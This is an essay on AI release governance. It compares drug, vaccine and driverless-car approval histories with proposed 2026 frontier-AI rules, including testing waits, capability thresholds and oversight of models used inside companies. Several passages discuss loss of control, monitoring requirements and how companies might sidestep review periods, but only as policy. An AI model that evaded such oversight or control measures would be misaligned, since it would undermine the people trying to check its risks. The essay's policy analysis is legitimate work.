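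Under a policy called parallel track, patients who couldn't join a trial could take the experimental drug while the trial continued. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval for serious illnesses. A company could sell a drug if it improved a surrogate endpoint, a measurement, such as the number of immune cells in the blood, that researchers expect to predict a real benefit. The company then had to complete a trial that showed whether patients actually did better.

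The policy did a lot of good. In 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that made HIV treatable, 42 days after its maker applied. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half the following year, as doctors prescribed such drugs in combination.

Surrogates can also mislead. The Concorde trial, which reported its first results in 1993, gave AZT to people who had HIV but no symptoms. Their immune cell counts rose, but they didn't live longer than people who started the drug later. In 1994, some activists who had fought for faster approval, by then members of the Treatment Action Group, asked for a large trial before the FDA approved the next drug, because they couldn't tell which of the existing drugs worked.

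Companies may also be slow to complete the later trial once they have a product to sell. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The follow-up trial found no benefit, but its results came out only in 2019, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. An AI developer that releases a model on the promise of further tests would have a similar reason to delay them.

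### The polio vaccine and the wrong batches

On 12 April 1955, scientists announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. About 1.8 million children had taken part in the trial, and more than 400,000 of them had received the vaccine. The American government licensed five manufacturers the same day, after an expert committee had deliberated for about two and a half hours. Officials had good reason to hurry, because polio had paralysed more than 20,000 Americans in 1952 and spread most in summer.

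Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, one of the five manufacturers. Salk's method used formaldehyde to kill the virus, but some of Cutter's batches still contained live virus. Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist, estimates in *The Cutter Incident* (2005) that Cutter's vaccine paralysed about 200 people and killed ten, including relatives and neighbours who caught polio from vaccinated children.

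A longer trial wouldn't have helped, because the children in it received vaccine from two other companies, Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis. Three laboratories checked each batch for that trial, but after issuing licences the government relied mostly on the manufacturers' own reports. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, found live virus in samples from Cutter when they paralysed her monkeys, but the committee licensed the company anyway. Spending a few weeks investigating Eddy's results and independently checking each batch would probably have prevented the disaster.

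So the government, like de Havilland with its Comet test cabin, had evidence about a product that differed from the one some people got.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and by 16 March the American company Moderna was injecting its first volunteers. The first two Covid vaccines that the FDA authorised took 11 months to develop, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken about ten years.

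Companies saved time by overlapping stages that normally run one after another. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech combined the phases of their American trial under one plan, so the large trial could start as soon as the early results were good enough. Regulators read the data as it arrived. The American government's Operation Warp Speed, which began with a budget of around $10 billion, paid companies to build factories and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have thrown those doses away. This risked money to save time but added little danger for the volunteers.

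The companies still ran large trials in which neither doctors nor volunteers knew who had received a placebo. In June the FDA said a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. Pfizer planned its final analysis for after 164 people in the trial had caught Covid, so nobody could choose a convenient moment to stop counting.

The pressure to go faster was strong, and President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. On 8 September the heads of nine rival companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. In October the FDA asked for at least two months of safety data on half the volunteers, which put approval beyond the election. AstraZeneca paused its American trial for about seven weeks after one volunteer fell ill with a neurological condition.

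| Vaccine | Large trial began | People in the trial | Covid cases, vaccine against placebo | First approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 27 July 2020 | About 43,500 | 8 against 162 | 2 December 2020 (Britain) |
| Moderna | 27 July 2020 | About 30,400 | 11 against 185 | 18 December 2020 (United States) |
| Sputnik V | 7 September 2020 | About 22,000 at the first analysis | 16 against 62, with three times as many people in the vaccine group | 11 August 2020 (Russia) |

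These trials still couldn't find very rare harms. In April 2021 American officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six people out of nearly seven million had developed a dangerous kind of blood clot. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial, so the trial had roughly a 2% chance of including even one such case. Officials found the problem through a system for reporting illnesses after vaccination, and allowed use to resume ten days after the pause, with a warning.

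Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. At that rate, even one more month of trials could have led to a very large number of deaths. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, describes the net benefits of the vaccines' accelerated approval as unprecedented. A company can't claim benefits on this scale for a new AI model just because it is better than last year's.

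### Sputnik V

When Russia registered its Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, on 11 August 2020, researchers had tried it on 76 people and hadn't started the large trial. Russia's government celebrated being first and named the vaccine after the Soviet satellite that reached space before any American one.

Sputnik V turned out to work well. The trial's first results, published in *The Lancet* in February 2021, put its efficacy at 91.6%. Other scientists pointed out discrepancies in the figures and complained that the researchers wouldn't share their data. But Zoltán Vokó and colleagues separately examined the records of 3.7 million people in Hungary, which was using several vaccines, and found that Sputnik V was about 86% effective against infection and 98% effective against death from Covid. That was roughly as good as the Western vaccines, though the groups who received each vaccine differed,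 so small differences in effectiveness mean little.

Registering it was still a bad decision, because nobody could have known this from tests on 76 people. A vaccine from the German company CureVac also did well in early tests, then proved only 48% effective in a trial of about 40,000 people. If Russia had registered a vaccine like that so early, millions of people would have believed they were much better protected than they were.

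Russia gained almost nothing from its gamble on registering Sputnik V early. It began mass vaccination in Moscow on 5 December 2020, three days before Britain began using the Pfizer vaccine. Early in 2021 the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, found that 62% of Russians didn't want Sputnik V. The early registration can't have reassured them, but it may not be the reason for their reluctance, since many Russians distrust their health authorities anyway.

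### The cost of waiting for perfect cars

Driverless cars are the closest of these examples to AI models, since they run on AI and their makers can change the software after release. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND asked when the United States should allow them on the roads. They compared three rules, which allowed the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Because nobody knew how fast the cars would spread or improve, they ran the comparison in 500 imagined futures.

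The 10% rule saved more lives in nearly all of them. It could save hundreds of thousands more lives than the stricter rules in the short term, and often more than half a million more over several decades.

Very little of the estimated gain from releasing driverless cars early comes from the first cars. About 37,000 people were dying on American roads each year. If cars that are 10% safer covered a tenth of all miles, they would save about 370 lives a year. If cars that are 90% safer covered four-fifths of all miles, they would save over 26,000. The large estimates of lives saved therefore depend on the assumption that makers learn from releasing mediocre cars early and so produce excellent ones sooner. Delaying the excellent cars by a year would cancel out about 70 years of benefit from the mediocre ones.

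A crash could cause such a delay. Kalra herself warned that a public backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry and lead to more deaths in the end. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than human and nearly perfect.

It is also hard to tell when a car is 10% safer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A company can hardly do that before release, so it has to rely on simulations and less serious crashes, which are more frequent, and expand the fleet as the evidence improves.

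### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, owned by General Motors, and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, both tried to expand on these terms in San Francisco, and Cruise went faster. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state asked Cruise to halve its fleet there. At the time, Cruise was preparing to enter about a dozen other cities. The New York Times later reported that people inside the company blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and that its chief executive had wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber dominated Lyft.

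On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A slower company might also have missed this fault, because so few crashes happen that way. Cruise's behaviour after the crash did more to ruin the company than the fault did. California suspended its permits three weeks later and said Cruise had failed to tell officials about the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, though they didn't find that staff had intended to deceive anyone. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis,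 after spending more than $10 billion.

Waymo started as a Google project in 2009. It typically put human safety drivers in its cars first, then let employees ride without them, then selected members of the public, and finally everyone. It repeated these stages city by city, and did not let the public ride on motorways until late 2025. The backlash that Kalra feared destroyed Cruise after its crash, but it did not stop the industry. Waymo kept its permits, and by April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

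Waymo's safety record looks very good, but much of the analysis comes from Waymo. Its researchers reported in a peer-reviewed paper in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. By September 2025, after 127 million miles, the company put the reduction at about 90%. American companies must report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the count, although the estimate for human drivers requires more judgement. In a joint study, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. These distances are too short to compare deaths, since even 127 million miles is less than half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

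Slow expansion didn't reveal every problem either. By late 2025, schools in Austin, Texas, had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo issued a recall in the form of a software update.

### What made speed safe

The Covid vaccine makers saved time by doing other work during the trials. AI developers can do the same by preparing servers and customer support while tests continue, or by testing unfinished versions of a model during training. But this saves them less time, because a vaccine company has to build factories, whereas a developer can copy a finished model in minutes. Most of the remaining wait is for the tests themselves. Results from an unfinished version may also not apply to the final one, just as earlier trial results did not apply to Cutter's polio vaccine.

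The vaccine makers also kept the most important test, partly because no major Western regulator would have approved a vaccine without it. AI developers sometimes do the same, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but they mostly choose their own tests and can shorten them. The pledge by nine drug companies suggests that rivals can agree not to skip a test, though agreeing was easier for them because they all knew which test they meant.

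Endpoints are harder to define for AI. Pfizer could count Covid cases, and Waymo can count crashes per million miles. The developer of the hypothetical model Heron could count how often it oversteps its instructions per million tasks, and set in advance a rate that would stop the release. But it can't wait to count epidemics that people start with Heron's help, because even one would be unacceptable. For that danger it needs a surrogate endpoint, such as how much Heron helps volunteers with harmless laboratory tasks. The Concorde trial is a reason to be careful with surrogates, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the outcome people care about.

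AI developers have nothing like Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government paid companies for vaccine doses it might never use. A developer that spends three more months on tests has to absorb the lost revenue itself. A government could reduce that loss by paying for the tests, or by buying early access to the model for hospitals and teams that defend software against attacks.

Liability can also give companies a reason to be careful. In 1958 a California jury found that Cutter hadn't been negligent but still had to pay damages because its vaccine wasn't safe. The Covid vaccine makers were protected from most American lawsuits, yet their vaccines were safe because they had to pass the trials. So a company that must pass a demanding test may not need the threat of a lawsuit. AI companies often face neither a demanding test nor a clear threat of being sued successfully. Courts are still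 deciding what developers owe to people their models have harmed, as in the Raine family's case against OpenAI. The European Union has gone further with a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects without being at fault. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Even strict liability would only weakly deter the worst disasters, since a company can't pay out more than it owns.

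## Who should decide when a model is released

An AI developer that delays a model for testing has no assurance that its rivals will do the same, whereas a drug company that runs a full trial knows that its rivals must run one too. AI developers could test more with less risk of falling behind if someone required all of them to produce the same evidence before release, but people disagree about who that should be.

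The table compares four arrangements. The third row describes an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and the fourth describes what Amodei has proposed since then.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who can block a release | How long it takes | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion under a published policy | The developer and any outsiders it invites | The developer's managers | As long as they choose | The managers decide whether to wait |
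| Agreement between companies | Each developer, perhaps with an outside auditor | Each developer, under pressure from the others | As long as they agree | The companies have to agree on this too |
| Voluntary government review | Government agencies | Nobody, on paper | Up to 30 days | The developer may go ahead |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | An agency or licensed testers | The government | Whatever the law allows, plus 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors | The law must decide whether silence means yes or no |

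### Company policies and the laws behind them

The people who trained a model know it best, and they can act on a worry without persuading anyone outside the company. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company's managers also choose the tests, decide what counts as passing and can rewrite the policy. OpenAI's policy has an exception that applies when less careful rivals release models, and Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism when it appeared.

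American states have begun to turn these policies into legal duties. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Amodei groups a third law, Illinois's SB 315, with these two.

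None of these laws requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model. An early version of New York's bill would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban. The penalties are small for the largest companies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue at the rate of $65 billion a year that Anthropic had reached by July.

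A company can also promise less to the state than to the public. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own separate policy. Disclosure laws still help outsiders notice when a company changes its standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic supported such laws at first because nobody knew which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so stricter rules might have missed the real risks. By June 2026, he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules.

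### Promises between companies

If no company wants to delay a release alone, several could promise to do so together. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the closest thing to such a promise so far, the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September. Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check the controls, brings in an outside auditor and makes an independent board committee responsible for the results.

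The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, doesn't provide a government-appointed auditor or a common test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but until those standards exist, two companies could keep their word while holding their models to quite different ones.

Even a precise promise to delay release is hard to sustain when several companies must keep it. If five companies agree to wait six months and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is only 59%. With ten companies, it falls to 35%. The first breach also gives the others a reason to follow. American competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel. Congress could exempt such agreements.

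Under OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, the companies would agree on capability thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed one. To cross the first, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor what the model was doing. The thresholds would also limit how far AI could surpass people, though the limits could rise as safeguards improved. The idea builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

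OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the right next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so a threshold could apply before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses the finished model.

However, perplexity is a poor basis for a rule that rivals have to trust. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Pachocki's admission that laboratories can't easily compare their figures. The measure also misses the gains from letting a model reason step by step, so a company could make its model much more capable without appearing to approach a threshold. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published for its own models. OpenAI has also left open how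 anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

### The summer of 2026

In May 2026 the White House was about to issue an order that would have offered the government up to 90 days with the most capable new models. It cancelled the signing after an overnight campaign by opponents including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

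On 2 June he signed a milder version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It cut the 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order gave government agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of how well models can hack, and a voluntary process for using the tests. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together.

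The order counts the 30 days back from the limited release to partners, not from the public release as news reports often said, so the public might wait considerably longer. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or approval. A developer can decline to take part, and nothing in the order stops a release if the government hasn't finished its tests after 30 days.

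The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models before the agencies had finished this plan, and two weeks after describing its oversight as voluntary. In mid-June, Anthropic took the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline a few days after releasing them. It was complying with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Anthropic presumably shut the models down for everyone because an online service can't easily check every user's nationality. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the government imposed the shutdown through an export-control order and that it lasted 19 days.

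On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. The company didn't name them. It released the model to the public on 9 July.

In both cases, the government was concerned about cybersecurity. Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos's hacking ability. Sacks accepted that there was some truth in the warning, but complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Fable was supposed to be a safer version of Mythos, so officials might reasonably have asked whether its safeguards worked.

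Many security experts thought the government had no good reason to act against Fable. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in the industry believed there was "any factual basis for this action". He had read an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks in it that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. If he was right, the suspension prevented very little harm, since attackers could use another model. Officials may have had evidence that Stamos hadn't seen, but they didn't publish any, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspension was a sensible precaution or a mistake.

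OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't reached the company's risk threshold, but that it was releasing the model in stages partly because the model might pose unforeseen dangers in combination with other tools. It objected to officials approving its customers, which it said shouldn't become "the long-term default". Earlier that month OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules for AI, as MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026) reports. The two views are compatible if OpenAI wants officials to make general rules but not to choose who may buy a particular product.

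There are good reasons to object to officials choosing customers. A hospital the government leaves off the list gets its defences later, and a company with friends in Washington may find it easier to get on. In June the government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a national security risk after it raised ethical concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. Officials may have had sound reasons to treat Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, but without published criteria Anthropic could not show otherwise.

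Both interruptions were shorter than the 30 days in the order, so government review didn't hold these models back for months, as some had feared. The greater problem was that officials acted before they had agreed on any tests. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said on the day Trump signed the order that it did "almost nothing" to protect people. Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, said the same day that its "voluntarism" was a fiction that would give officials more control. Events that summer partly supported both critics, because companies had no legal duty to submit their models for tests, yet officials still decided who could use them.

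The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but it kept the contents secret. They were still secret in September, when Altman called the process "productive" after OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or reveal who took part.

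De Mooy accepts that the government should review the most dangerous models, and suggests how to do so without revealing secrets. Export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. With a public threshold for AI, a developer would know in advance whether officials would want to test its model. De Mooy also wants time limits and clear outcomes. Under such rules, a company in Anthropic's position could at least have argued that its model fell below the threshold or that the government had taken too long.

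### A power to refuse

The European Union's AI Act is the law that comes closest to giving a government power over releases. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

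Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales, which is nearly $2 billion for a company with sales of $65 billion. But a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, and the model stays on sale if the Commission is slow to act.

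Amodei's June proposal would let the American government block or reverse the release of a model if testers found unacceptable risks. Qualified outsiders would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wanted the government's power limited to those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism. Also in June, the government made his company withdraw two models, with no such protection in place.

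Amodei's November proposal goes further. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors. If a new model was much more capable than earlier ones, the company couldn't use it to develop further frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend that period. Regulators could also stop companies from crossing capability thresholds, which Amodei doesn't specify, unless their safety had improved to match.

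He wants a federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. A developer with a certificate could then still be sued if the official test had missed something.

OpenAI also supports mandatory rules. In September it called for national safety requirements based on what models can do, and backed four Californian bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. Two bills in Congress would address the summer's secrecy. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, and the other would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

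### When the tester is late

Any law that makes companies wait for a test needs a rule for what happens if the tester doesn't finish. Until 1962, American drug law let a company sell a new drug if the FDA didn't respond in time, but since then the company has had to wait for approval. With AI, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through under the first rule, while the second allows officials to block a model by doing nothing, without ever giving a reason that a court could examine.

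When an agency misses its testing deadline, the rule should depend on whether anyone can undo the release. Suppose the agency has 60 days to test Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, and fails to finish. A law could let the developer offer Heron as an online service on day 61, because the agency could still order it to shut the service down. The developer would have to wait for the test result before publishing the weights. The online service should also wait if early tests suggest that Heron could help someone start an epidemic, because a shutdown might come too late.

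Delays are likely. The big American developers were launching or updating about 12 models a month in September. At that rate, testers would have to work on 12 models at once if each test took 30 days. An agency with enough staff for six would have a queue of 36 after six months, and a model joining it then would wait half a year for its test to start. The agency could shorten the queue by ignoring minor updates, but GPT-6.1 Astra was an update too. It would probably need to check every update quickly and fully test those that behaved differently.

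Private testers could add capacity, but if developers choose and pay them, the testers have a reason to be lenient. The FAA had a similar problem when it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The government could reduce the problem by assigning testers to companies and collecting the fees itself. thezvi supports mandatory tests but doubts that they would constrain companies, since the leading developers already test their models and a company that wanted to could write a reassuring risk report.

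### Who gains from the rules

Critics suspected Amodei's motives as soon as he made his first proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that rivals would accuse Anthropic of trying to use strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In November, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly complained that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and then shut everyone else out (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). CEI (2026), a free-market think tank, objects more generally that plans for governing AI entangle business with government.

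Amodei answers that the law would apply only to frontier companies, so a start-up that adapts an existing model would have nothing to do. The charge is more plausible for a company trying to catch up, because it would face rules that its larger rivals had helped to shape. The cost of the tests might not be a great obstacle. If a test cost $10 million, for example, it would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train. Delay would favour established companies more than the cost would, because they could keep selling their current models while a newcomer waited for permission to launch its first. A deadline for the tester and a right to appeal would both limit this advantage.

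Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but not about making the regulator behave. That is unfair to the June proposal, which limits the government's power to four dangers and calls for protection against arbitrary decisions. But "national security", which Diario TI lists among the subjects of the November tests, is much vaguer than those four dangers. After the summer of 2026, a company could reasonably want a law to define it.

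### Open weights and foreign rivals

A regulator can't reverse a release once the developer has published the weights, so it has to find any danger in an open model beforehand. Because it has to assume that users will remove the safeguards, testers would need to retrain the model as a criminal might and see what it could do. The law could still allow open models that gave no serious help with weapons or cyberattacks even after this retraining. It would ban the most dangerous ones, and the same threshold would probably rule out more open models as AI improved. Small defenders who rely on free models would be among those harmed.

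A country that makes its own companies wait can also bar foreign companies from selling a model within its borders, but it can't stop them from developing one. Amodei thinks Chinese developers are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. Suppose an American company and a Chinese rival each produce a new generation every six months, with the rival six months behind. If a 90-day wait lengthened the American cycle to nine months, the rival would catch up in 18 months. With a 60-day wait, it would take about two years.

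These figures exaggerate the danger, because Amodei's rule would bar only the new model from the research. The company's staff could keep using older models, so each generation would take less than three extra months. The Chinese developer would slow down too if it was learning from American models. Amodei wants to pair the waiting period with tighter controls on exports of AI chips and limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed him all year on China and open models. Nvidia would lose sales under such controls, but Huang could still be right about whether they work.

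Google is another rival that a voluntary pause can't hold back. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delays. As far as American companies are concerned, this is a strong argument for a law, since it would impose the same waiting period on Google and Anthropic.

### Models that stay inside the company

A review of public releases doesn't address the danger from a company's own use of a model. It can increase that danger, because a company that can't sell a model may use it more heavily for research, which widens the gap between internal and public models. The June order covers only models that a developer plans to release to partners, and the EU's AI Act mostly applies once a model is on the market. California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal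 use of models, but it can't order them to stop that use.

Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is meant to fill this gap. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build a better one, and Qi thought this kind of review could justify a delay. The agency could extend the wait if a model worried it.

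Much would depend on when the wait began. If it started when a company declared a model finished, the company could keep training the model and using it for research without ever declaring it finished. The company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps, so that none was "much more capable" than the last. A better law would start the wait when staff first used a model for research, and would compare the model with the last one that had completed a wait. Outside evaluators working within the company could check both, provided they could see how staff were using the model.

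Some critics think all this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban would avoid the problem of late testing, because nobody would need to judge individual superintelligent systems. But an agency would still have to decide which models were too close to superintelligence and check what companies were doing in private.

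Congress could take up these proposals in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses. A bill would then need either Trump's approval or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Trump withdrew the May order rather than risk slowing American companies down.
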